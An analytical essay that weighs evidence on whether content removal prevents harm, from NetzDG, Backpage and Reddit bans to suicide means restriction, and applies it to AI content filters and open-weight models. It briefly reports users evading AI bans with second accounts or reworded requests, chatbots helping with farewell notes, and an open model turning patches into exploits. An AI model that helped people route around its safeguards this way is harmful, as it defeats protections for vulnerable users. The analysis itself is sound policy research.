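The law more likely than not prevented some attacks, but the number is very uncertain. Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán, in *Moderating Without Censuring*, call their study direct causal evidence that moderation can reduce violence, but say it is unclear whether a similar law would have the same effect elsewhere. Few other researchers have tested the law's effectiveness. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate*, a qualitative study of the NetzDG, attributes this partly to a lack of accessible data.

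### How the law could have prevented attacks

Online posts might contribute to violence by changing what people think of refugees, or by helping people who already hate refugees find each other and act. Jiménez Durán and colleagues looked for evidence of both effects.

A large German household survey recorded the same people's answers to the same questions about refugees in 2016 and 2018. If the law had worked by making people less hostile, regular social media users should have become more positive about refugees than people who seldom or never used it. They did not, and neither did the AfD supporters among them. This makes a broad change in attitudes unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a change among the very few people who might attack somebody, because a survey of about 18,000 people would include hardly any of them.

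To test whether the law made attacks harder to coordinate, the team read the incident descriptions and noted how many people took part in each attack. The estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) go further and conclude that the law disrupted "the channels that turn hatred into violence".

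The evidence for coordination is weaker than that phrase suggests. Incident descriptions gave the number of attackers in only 9% of cases. Within that 9%, group attacks seem to have been more common than attacks by individuals. If they were twice as common to begin with, a fall twice as large would be the same percentage fall as for individual attacks. Highly toxic users' tweets about refugees became less threatening after the law, but AfD followers' tweets did not. Coordination remains a reasonable explanation, especially as studies of social media elsewhere have found something similar, but the German data would look much the same if the law had instead discouraged individuals.

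The law may have caused harm that these figures don't measure. The researchers found no sign that people stopped discussing controversial subjects, and visits to the regulated platforms rose by about 9% compared with other sites and countries. But Germany fell from third to seventeenth in an expert index of freedom of expression between 2016 and 2020, and nobody knows whether the law contributed. *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?* (Alkiviadou, 2025) argues that such laws endanger free expression, and even the principle of non-discrimination, because they leave private companies to decide what is illegal.

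### Closing sites that sex workers used

The best-known attempt in the United States to prevent harm by removing online content targeted advertisements for sex. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, had an "erotic services" section from 2002 to 2010, which sex workers used to find clients. After that section closed, much of this advertising moved to another site, Backpage, which traffickers used to sell children as well as adults. Tjaden and Makin (2024), in *Negotiated Safety?*, note that earlier research had linked both sites to the victimisation of women, which helped bring about the closures.

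In April 2018, federal authorities seized Backpage. Days later, President Trump signed FOSTA-SESTA, which made it a crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution and made it easier to sue sites over sex trafficking. Craigslist had already closed its personal ads because of the new legal risk. The law did not cause Backpage's closure, although people often discuss the two together.

Sex workers objected that the sites had made them safer. A woman who advertised online could work indoors instead of on the street. She could exchange messages with a client before meeting, check his name or number, and turn him down if something seemed wrong. If the sites did make sex workers safer, removing the advertisements could increase violence even if it also stopped some trafficking.

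*Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2024) tested part of this argument. Craigslist opened its erotic services section in different cities at different times, so the economists could compare cities that had it with cities that did not have it yet. They estimate that the section reduced homicides of women by 12% to 18% and reported rapes by 7% to 9%. They suggest this was because more sex workers moved indoors, screened their clients better, and found suitable ones more easily.

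These would be enormous effects for a page of advertisements, and the homicide estimate has moved around considerably since the team first published it.

| Version | Estimated fall in homicides of women |
|---|---|
| Draft, November 2017 | 17.4% |
| Conference slides, December 2017 | 1% to 17% |
| Draft, January 2019 | 10% |
| Journal article, 2024 | 12% to 18% |

Journalists widely quoted the first figure, from the 2017 draft of *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp), during the debate over FOSTA-SESTA. A month after that draft, the team's slides gave a much wider range and described the estimates for rape as imprecise. The 10% figure appears in the conclusion of the 2019 draft, along with an estimate of 1,400 lives saved. COYOTE RI, a sex workers' rights group, republished that draft as *Exploring "Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women"*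 (2019). The result ranges from 1% to 18% across versions, so it evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers do the analysis. Estimates often change as researchers improve their methods, and the journal article includes checks for a bias that can arise when places adopt something at different times.

A rough calculation gives another reason for doubt. The estimates cover all murdered women, not just sex workers, so a 15% fall is possible only if at least 15% of the women who would have been murdered had some connection to the sex trade. More than 3,000 American women were murdered in a typical year at the time, and 15% of 3,000 is 450. At the homicide rate given in the 2017 slides for women in prostitution, 204 per 100,000, there would have to be about 220,000 such women for 450 to be murdered in a year, and Craigslist would have had to prevent every one of those deaths. An effect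 of a few percent would be much more plausible, but also much harder to detect because most cities have so few homicides.

*Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* is a detailed rebuttal of the early drafts. It disputes their methods and the use of their findings to argue against FOSTA-SESTA. The second objection has merit even if the Craigslist estimates are correct, because the study measured what happened when a site opened in the 2000s, and closing a site in 2018 need not have the opposite effect. By then, some sex workers had regular clients, private lists of dangerous men, and other places to advertise. Others may have depended on Backpage completely, and for them a sudden closure could have been worse than never having had the site.

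The effect of the 2018 closures is difficult to measure directly because they happened everywhere at once. Researchers can compare cities where people had used the sites heavily with cities where they had used them little, much as the German team compared municipalities by their number of AfD followers. This comparison has similar problems, since cities with many advertisements differ from other cities in ways that also affect crime. The closures of Backpage and Craigslist's personals and the new law also came so close together that their effects are almost impossible to separate.

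The closures' effects on law enforcement are better documented. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office, found that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offence only once by March 2021, partly because older laws already served their purposes. After Backpage closed, the trade spread over many sites, some of which moved abroad. Investigators told the auditors that this made it harder to gather tips and evidence, because foreign companies are less likely to answer requests from American police. The closures may therefore have made some trafficking victims harder to find, although the auditors did not estimate how many.

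### What people used the content for

The German and American results are less contradictory than they look, because people used the removed content for different purposes. A post calling for attacks on refugees can incite readers or help attackers find each other, and it probably protects no one. A trafficker might use an advertisement for sex to sell a victim, but an independent sex worker might use one to choose which clients to meet. Removing these advertisements affects both, and in the formula given earlier, the extra assaults on sex workers count as harm caused by the filter.

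Which effect is larger depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. Suppose 10,000 people advertise on a site, traffickers control 100 of them, and closing the site protects 10 of those 100 from serious harm. If the closure also raises the risk of a serious assault by 0.2 percentage points for each of the other 9,900, there will be about 20 more assaults, and it does more harm than good. With an increase of only 0.05 points, there will be about 5 more, and it does more good than harm. Those two increases in risk would be very hard to tell apart in crime statistics.

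The measures also differed in how much they removed. The NetzDG required companies to judge individual posts against existing criminal law, and the companies left most of the reported posts up. The American closures removed every advertisement, along with the messages and contact details that some sex workers relied on to check their clients. A filter on an AI service can resemble either one, and Anthropic's first biology filter on Claude Fable 5 was more like a site closure.

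## Where people go when content is blocked

When Backpage closed, its advertisers spread across many other sites. Researchers have also followed members of banned forums, users of a social network that went offline, and customers of websites that sell cyberattacks. These groups' later behavior gives some idea of how large the substitution share (s in the earlier formula) can be.

A study of displacement can measure how many people move, how active they are after moving, or whether they do more or less harm. These don't always change together. If half of a forum's members move to a new site and each posts twice as often, the total number of posts stays the same, but the number of people they hurt could rise or fall. Most studies measure movement or activity, though people often cite them as evidence about harm.

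### Forums that Reddit closed

In 2015 the discussion site Reddit banned several of its user-run forums, called subreddits, for harassment. They included r/fatpeoplehate, whose members posted photographs of overweight people to mock them, and a smaller forum devoted to racist abuse of Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) compared 22,211 regular members of r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 of the racist forum with equal numbers of similar users from related forums that stayed open.

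After Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, 21% of its members stopped posting anywhere on the site, compared with 10% of their comparison group. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. Among members of the two forums who stayed on Reddit, the use of hateful words fell by 91% and 81% relative to the comparison groups. Hateful language didn't rise significantly in the subreddits they moved into.

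The ban evidently made Reddit less hateful, but the study's method exaggerates how much people's behaviour changed. The researchers took their list of hateful words from the banned forums, and their "before" figures seem to include posts from those forums. Closing the forums would therefore lower the count even if nobody changed how they wrote elsewhere.

The team also found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames on Voat, a near-copy of Reddit with hardly any moderation. They concluded that Reddit's actions "likely did not make the internet safer or less hateful". This was a guess, because they had measured hateful language only on Reddit.

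*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many people moved to Voat after Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate. Matching usernames misses anyone who picked a new name, so the team counted the new accounts that joined Voat's version of the forum in the six months after the ban, subtracted the number expected from the earlier trend, and assumed that the rest came from Reddit. This gave 13,342 people, or 19% of the 70,739 who had recently posted on r/fatpeoplehate. Matching usernames suggested that four-fifths of those who moved also kept using Reddit, so only 4% of the forum's members switched to Voat and stopped using Reddit.

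The same method produced a very different result for r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory that Reddit banned in 2018. About 73% of its members joined Voat, and 32% left Reddit entirely for Voat. Monti and colleagues suggest that QAnon was part of its followers' identity, while mocking overweight people was a casual pastime. That is plausible, but Voat was also tiny in 2015, and by 2018 it already had QAnon communities for people to join. Some of the new Voat accounts may also have belonged to QAnon followers who had never used the subreddit.

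Other communities set up their own websites. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two that moved from Reddit in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who believe their looks shut them out of relationships, in 2017, and restricted r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum, in 2020. The study compared each community's last 120 days on Reddit with its first 120 days on its new site. The table combines these results with those of Monti and colleagues.

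| Forum | New home | People | Activity | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate | Voat | 19% of members joined | Lower per person | Up from 29% to 36% of messages |
| r/GreatAwakening | Voat | 73% of members joined | Lower, but nearly unchanged among those who left Reddit | Up from 21% to 30% of messages |
| r/The_Donald | Its own site | 48% as many users as before | 55% fewer posts a day | Up by 42% in posts about the group's usual targets |
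| r/Incels | Its own site | 13% as many users as before | 73% fewer posts a day | No clear change |

When the researchers matched usernames, they found that individuals typically posted less after moving to the new websites, by about 43% in the case of r/The_Donald. The average user on both new websites still posted more than the average user had on Reddit, but the people who moved had been heavy posters to begin with, so the higher average doesn't show that the bans made people more active.

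On that forum, the number of posts fell but toxicity rose. If the rise in toxicity applied to all posts, the number of toxic posts would have fallen by about a third (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64). The true fall may be smaller, because the study didn't count what people posted elsewhere. After Reddit banned r/Incels, for example, an older subreddit called r/Braincels reportedly became popular. The researchers say nobody knows how such measures relate to real-world harm, so they can't tell whether a smaller but more toxic community is an improvement.

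### Estimating a substitution share from Parler

To estimate how much activity moves, researchers need to see everywhere people might go. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) came close. Parler was a lightly moderated social network popular with the American far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February. The study used data from the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it track their browsing, to measure visits to Parler and ten similar "fringe" services, such as Gab and Telegram.

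The team used difference-in-differences to compare 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites but rarely Parler. The outcome was the chance that a person visited a given type of site on a given day. The substitution share is the rise in visits to other fringe sites divided by the fall in visits to Parler.

| | On computers | On phones |
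|---|---|---|
| Fall in daily use of Parler | 7.4 points | 17.6 points |
| Rise in daily use of other fringe sites | 10.9 points | 15.9 points |
| Substitution share | 1.47 | 0.90 |

Taken literally, a share of 1.47 means that visits elsewhere rose by more than visits to Parler fell. This is partly because the data counted some people who kept opening the dead site as active, so the true loss was larger than 7.4 points. Chance also affects the estimates. On phones, the 95% interval for the rise is 10.2 to 21.7 points, so even if the fall of 17.6 points is exactly right, the share could be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.23. The safest interpretation is that most, and possibly all, of the activity moved.

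This share is much higher than the one for r/fatpeoplehate, perhaps because Parler's users could choose among several established rivals. The share is based on visits, and the study doesn't show whether people found equivalent material on the other sites or became more or less likely to commit violence.

### Removing speakers from Twitter

After the Capitol attack, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, studied a panel of more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation circulated on the site afterwards. The number of people in the panel who shared QAnon material fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

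Some of the audience seems to have turned to other accounts on Twitter. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that other right-wing communities then made up a larger proportion of the content. Removing one group raises every other group's share, which explains part of this increase, but it can't explain why tweets from right-wing commentators also spread 88% more widely than before.

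An earlier analysis cited in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* found that people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic once they joined Gab. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that bans reduced the attention influencers received across the internet as a whole. These findings are compatible if banned people post more often to a smaller audience. Losing an audience probably limits the harm from propaganda, but it doesn't stop someone who wants private instructions from a chatbot.

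### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with substantial adult content to verify visitors' ages, and 17 other states passed similar laws. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to compare these states with synthetic controls. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, and searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%. People also searched more for VPNs, services that get around a state law by hiding a user's location.

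The two percentages have different bases, so they don't show that nearly everyone who left one site went to the other. Suppose the complying site had 100 searches and the other had 40. The first then lost 51 and the second gained 19, so the substitution share is about 38%. If the two sites had been equally popular, the share would be 94%. VPNs also make the calculation harder, because a person who uses one appears to be in another state and drops out of the local figures.

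The laws are meant to protect children, but search data don't separate children from adults. The fall in searches might have come mostly from adults who didn't want to upload identification. The data also don't show whether the people who switched to a site that ignored the law saw more harmful material there.

### Websites that sell cyberattacks

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks to anyone, including people with no technical skill. Police closures of booters are unusually informative because the attacks are themselves the harm, and companies that run networks can count them.

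In December 2018, the FBI took down 15 booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic through a major internet exchange and two internet providers. Attack traffic fell only temporarily, and one booter soon returned at a new address.

Police in several countries began a much larger operation in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) found that the first wave of booter closures cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for about six weeks at most. A second wave made little difference. Booters that reopened at new addresses had 80–90% fewer visitors than before.

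Attacks recovered, presumably because customers found other sellers, so tracking only those reopened sites would have made the operation look like a lasting success. Even if the fall had stayed at its full size for six weeks, the police would have prevented 1.2 to 2.4 weeks' worth of attacks, or 2–5% of a year's total. That may well be worth the effort, but the weak second wave suggests that police can't get the same result each time they repeat the operation.

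### What a blocked AI user can turn to

There seems to be no published estimate of the substitution share for an AI filter. In one respect, AI users can switch more easily than any of the groups above, because a chatbot, unlike a forum, is useful even if nobody else moves to it.

The nearest alternative for a blocked user is the same service, where they can reword the request or open a second account. The attacker in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada opened a second account after a ban. The next nearest is a search engine. Uplift trials compare the two, because their control groups had only the internet. The internet was nearly as good as an AI model for laboratory work in mid-2025, but much worse for biology problems on a computer. Search should become a poorer substitute as models improve.

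Another company's model may give the same help without a filter. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model was only a few months behind the leading American models on such tasks. For users who know where to look, the substitution share depends on the least restrictive model that is good enough for the job. A stricter filter at one company may prevent little harm if a capable rival has no filter. The Parler researchers reached a similar view about social media and suggested acting against several fringe sites at once.

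Open-weight models are the hardest substitute to deal with, because users can remove any filter and the developer can't recall the model. They trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

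The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier tested two other open-weight models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap has widened since.

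All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of test questions, found that open models trailed the best models by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make their models look closer to the best than they are.

### How a filter buys time

A new closed model can sometimes do things that no open-weight model can do yet. Until an open-weight model catches up, a filter on the closed model blocks help that people can't easily get elsewhere, so s is low. After that, s rises and the filter prevents much less harm.

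The earlier formula can be used to illustrate how much harm the delay prevents. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful requests a month for help that only the newest models can give, with r = 0.95 and c = 0.001. Suppose also that s is 0.2 until an open-weight model catches up and 0.9 from then on. The filter averts 0.76 harms a month before the open-weight model catches up and 0.095 a month afterward.

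| Time until an open-weight model catches up | Harms averted in the first year |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.1 |
| 7 months | 5.8 |
| More than a year | 9.1 |

In later years, the filter would avert only about 1.1 harms a year. These invented figures leave out any harm the filter causes, which wouldn't shrink in the same way because a false positive is as inconvenient in the second year as in the first. A filter that was worth having at launch may therefore not be worth keeping unchanged.

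The delay helps more if somebody uses it to prepare. Software companies, for instance, can use the newest model to find and fix weaknesses before criminals have anything as good. They may have to work fast. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

Developers of open-weight models can also lengthen the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training before releasing it, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept more than four-fifths of its improvement. Users can switch off a classifier, but to undo this change they would need enough skill and money to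 train the missing material back in.

The three-month gap between open-weight and closed models is an average, so it may be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous ability. An open-weight model might match a closed one at programming long before it does at virology, or the other way round. To find out how long a filter delays access to an ability, a developer would have to test open-weight models on the task the filter blocks.

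### Who gives up when switching takes effort

Even when a good substitute exists, many people don't use it. Voat was free and worked much like Reddit, yet 65% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stayed on Reddit and never joined Voat. The booters that reopened offered the same service at a new address but still lost most of their visitors. The main argument for filtering content that people can find elsewhere is that a little extra effort, or friction, may stop someone who is acting on impulse or doesn't know where else to go.

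AI users who are blocked can open another chatbot in seconds, but running the best open-weight model privately is difficult. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the model's predecessor, which has the same base, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). That is far too many for an ordinary computer. Most people would have to use a smaller, less capable model or pay a hosting company, which could add its own filter and keep records of what they ask.

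Friction may mainly stop people who were unlikely to cause harm. Members who cared most about a banned forum were the most likely to follow it elsewhere, and someone planning an attack will probably try harder than someone who is curious. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 harmful requests came from people who intended harm, each of whom was 10 percentage points less likely to cause it without the help. The rest came from curious people. Suppose a filter blocks all 10,000 requests, and half of the curious people find a substitute but 90% of the dangerous ones do. The average substitution share is then about 0.5, and using it in the formula gives 5 harms averted. The correct number is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so a developer who measured substitution across all blocked users would overstate the benefit fivefold.

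Unskilled people don't always give up when they are blocked. Booters sell attacks to customers who can't carry them out themselves, and within six weeks of the largest booter closures, attacks were back to their usual level. Those customers only had to find another seller. Blocking should work better when an unskilled person would have to learn something difficult to get around it, such as how to set up and retrain a large model.

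The objection that people will find blocked content elsewhere is weakest when the intention is brief. A person in crisis may be completely determined to act at midnight and no longer want to by morning, so a delay of a few hours can matter even if every substitute is still available. Suicide researchers have tested this directly by recording whether people switch to another method when one becomes harder to obtain.

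## Restricting suicide and self-harm content

Means restriction is any measure that makes a lethal method of suicide harder to reach. Like a content filter, it puts an obstacle in someone's way without treating the distress behind the attempt. But means restriction is supported by decades of data on deaths, and content filters are not.

### Restricting access to methods

*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) brought together 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies. Some of the largest effects came from physical barriers at sites of repeated suicides. One review found that suicides at those sites fell by 86%, while suicides at similar sites nearby rose by 44%.

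If, for example, 10 people a year had died at the site and 8 at others nearby, the barrier would prevent 8.6 deaths a year at the site, but about 3.5 more people would die nearby. The substitution share would be 41%, and about five fewer people would die each year. Steeg and colleagues judge that the fall did outweigh the rise. Another review pooled seven studies and found no significant increase at other sites, but its estimate was less precise. Its central estimate was a 46% rise, almost the same as the first review's, with an interval from a 16% fall to a 154% rise, so it doesn't show that nobody went elsewhere.

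National bans on certain highly toxic products are the other well-measured example. In the better studies, deaths involving the banned products fell by 28–61%, and suicides by all methods fell by 7–45%. The second range matters more because it includes people who switched to another method and died. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* found that deaths by another method rose after that country's restrictions, but much less than deaths from the restricted products fell, so the overall suicide rate dropped markedly.

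Substitution is sometimes larger. Researchers studied one restriction in 13 countries and found that deaths by the restricted method fell in all of them, but deaths by other methods rose in eight. Some of those rises may have had other causes. The evidence is also weaker than one might expect from 20 reviews. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of them as critically low in quality, and the reviews of barriers repeatedly drew on the same few sites.

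*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, explains why restricting access to a method works even though alternatives exist. Many attempts are impulsive, and people are often discouraged when their preferred method isn't at hand. Switching methods takes time because they may have to find an alternative, make a new plan or travel.

People who switch to another method may also survive. Suppose 100 people would have attempted suicide by a method that kills half of them. After a restriction, 40 make no attempt and 60 switch to a method that kills one in ten. Deaths fall from 50 to 6. The substitution share is 60% if we count attempts but 12% if we count deaths.

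A filter removes information from only one of the places people can find it, whereas a ban can remove a product from every shop in a country. Some of the people a filter blocks will also already know the information they asked for. The argument that obstacles can prevent suicides because many attempts are impulsive still applies to filters, but the effect on deaths may not be as large as that of a ban.

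### Reports of suicide in the news

Studies of news coverage test more directly whether information affects suicide. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared deaths before and after media reports. After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by 13% over a period that was typically about four weeks. In the United States, which has about 48,800 suicides a year, a 13% rise would mean roughly 530 extra deaths in a month.

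When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. Copying the method probably doesn't explain the whole rise in suicides, though. If the method accounted for a quarter of all suicides, a 30% rise would add only 7.5% to the total. This is a rough check because the two figures come from different sets of studies. Still, it suggests that a filter that removed only method details would leave part of the effect in place.

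Not every celebrity death has this effect. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* found no apparent increase in suicides there after the actor Robin Williams died, although three studies did find increases.

Many countries have guidelines that ask journalists reporting on suicide to leave out the method and avoid sensational language. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies of what happened after such guidelines came out. Reports became 33% more likely to leave out the method, but only three of the studies measured suicides.

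| What changed | Change in suicides | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Media reported a celebrity's suicide | +13% | +8% to +18% |
| Media reported the celebrity's method (deaths by that method) | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| One more article about suicide of any kind | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% |
| Reporting guidelines came out | −3% | −16% to +11% |

The third row is weaker evidence that ordinary reporting is harmless than it appears, because it gives the change for a single article. If the effect compounded with each article, 50 more articles would be associated with about 10% more suicides, with an interval from a 14% fall to a 49% rise. That interval is too wide to show whether heavy coverage is harmful.

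The estimate for guidelines is also too imprecise to show whether they save lives. If two celebrity deaths a year each raised suicides by 13% for a month, and guidelines halved that effect, suicides over the year would fall by only about 1%, which three studies could easily miss. The largest fall was in Austria, mostly in regions where journalists worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. Canada's guidelines did less well, and some journalists there opposed them. Better cooperation might explain the difference, but so might other changes in those places at the same time.

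Evidence from South Korea hints that guidelines limit imitative suicides, known as the Werther effect. *The Werther effect following the suicides of three korean celebrities (2017–2018)* found that suicides still rose after those deaths, but by less than in studies from before the latest guidelines. The guidelines may not explain the difference, because some celebrities attract more attention than others, and much of the material on video sites and social networks did not follow the guidelines.

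### Stories about getting through a crisis

Some information about suicide seems to protect people. *Is the narrative the message?* sorted media reports by the kind of story they told. Suicides fell after stories about people coping with a crisis, rose after harmful ones, and changed little after the rest. A few research teams have run randomised trials of coping stories, according to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, but their main outcome was suicidal thoughts, not attempts or deaths. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* cites a meta-analysis in which vulnerable people benefited most.

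This seriously complicates filter design. People may well need to read or talk about suicide to recover from a crisis, whereas no one needs a banned toxic product to do so. A filter that treats every mention of suicide alike will remove protective material along with the harmful. The evidence is strongest for withholding details of methods and weakest for blocking the whole topic.

### Limits on self-harm content online

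In 2019, several social media platforms began removing or blurring more self-harm content and directing users to sources of help. In 2022, Marchant, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 5,294 people about these changes (*Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, 2026). Most were aged 16 to 24, and 95% had a history of self-harm.

Their answers give strong reasons to worry about the content. About 77% of those with a history of self-harm said they had hurt themselves more severely because they saw it, and 83% of respondents had seen such content without searching for it. But the restrictions don't seem to have changed much. Only 35% said the new policies had affected what they saw, and 10% what they posted. Half thought the restrictions made social media safer. More than 90% said they would probably click on a censored post, so blurring may do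 little to stop people who are already curious.

The survey also found signs of harm from the restrictions. 79% of respondents thought the restrictions could make a person feel bad or isolated. About 90% of those who had had a post removed by a platform said the removal was harmful to them at the time, and they objected most when the post only showed scars. In focus groups held before the survey, participants said restrictions could make people less likely to open up in future.

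Marchant and colleagues recruited volunteers through a self-harm research register and social media, so people with strong feelings about the policies may have been more likely to answer. They asked for opinions and memories and had no measure of self-harm from before and after 2019. Earlier research rarely had one either. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram* (Picardo, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) found ten studies from the previous decade, only one of which looked at the link between posts and self-harm offline.

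*Association Between Prosuicide Website Searches Through Google and Suicide Death* (Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues, 2024) compared monthly US searches for websites that encourage suicide with suicides from 2010 to 2021. Among adults aged 25 to 64, suicides were up to 10% higher in the month after searches rose. Among people aged 10 to 24, searches were not significantly associated with total suicides. Deaths by two methods were higher when searches rose, while deaths by a third were lower in the following months.

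That pattern among young people could mean that the sites influence how people attempt suicide more than whether they do. It could also be due to chance, because the team tested many combinations of age, sex, method and delay. People who are already suicidal may also search for the sites, so searches and deaths could rise together even if the sites had no effect.

Blocking such a site in one country would be a better test. According to Computer Weekly, one forum began blocking UK visitors after Ofcom opened an investigation in April 2025. A charity had linked the forum to at least 133 UK deaths over five years, or about 27 a year. That is too few to stand out in the national total, but a fall might show up in the deaths that investigators connect to the forum. UK users could also get around the block with a VPN.

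### What OpenAI reports about ChatGPT

A chatbot can supply dangerous information, as a website can, but it can also detect that the person asking is in trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) points out that with 900 million users, this is about 1.35 million people a week.

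OpenAI estimated that a model update and other safeguards had cut by 65% the rate of replies that fell short of its rules on suicide and self-harm. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader rated 91% of the new model's replies as compliant, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

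These figures are all surrogate measures because they describe what ChatGPT wrote, not what users did next. The 65% fall is also hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give a starting point. If 10% of replies had been poor, the fall would take that to 3.5%, but if only 1% had been poor, it would take that to 0.35%, and far fewer people would have noticed any difference. The standard for judging replies is also open to dispute, since the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71–77% of their ratings.

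Even perfect replies would have an uncertain effect on deaths. At the US suicide rate, about 2,400 people in a population of 900 million would die by suicide in an average week. If all of them had told ChatGPT about their plans that week, they would make up only about 1 in 560 of the users OpenAI counted. A 65% fall in poor replies could therefore prevent many deaths or hardly any, depending on whether those few people received better replies and whether the replies changed what they did.

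ChatGPT also has a separate blocking system. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that this system had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was. Lowering the threshold would block more of this content, but it would also interrupt more people who only wanted to talk.

### Tests of chatbots in simulated crises

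Independent tests suggest that chatbots have become much less likely to do obvious harm. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, as Axios reported in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). But most still helped too readily with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. The company Mpathic similarly found that six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but missed risks that were subtle or built up over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

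TIME's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) described new research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but poor at referring people to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in detail. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. They also revised a model's draft criteria for a good reply in each conversation. Three AI models then graded the replies of 25 leading models against these criteria. The table gives the share of criteria met, weighted by importance, for six of the seven categories.

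| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98% | 99% |
| Avoid harmful content | 95% | 97% |
| Show compassion | 85% | 97% |
| Recognise the crisis | 83% | 93% |
| Direct the person to suitable help | 70% | 87% |
| Calm the situation | 46% | 75% |

Models did best at avoiding things and worst at taking action. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time. Rein and colleagues examined 200 such conversations and found that 94.5% still included some route to a human being, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The common failure was incomplete or generic advice. The 5.5% that offered no route work out at about 2% of all the crises that models recognised.

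It is hard to know how much the missing steps matter. Longer replies scored higher, and the top model's typical reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 for the median model. Someone in acute distress may not read that much. Adjusting for length moved the top model from first place to seventh, though the adjustment may be too harsh because useful advice adds length.

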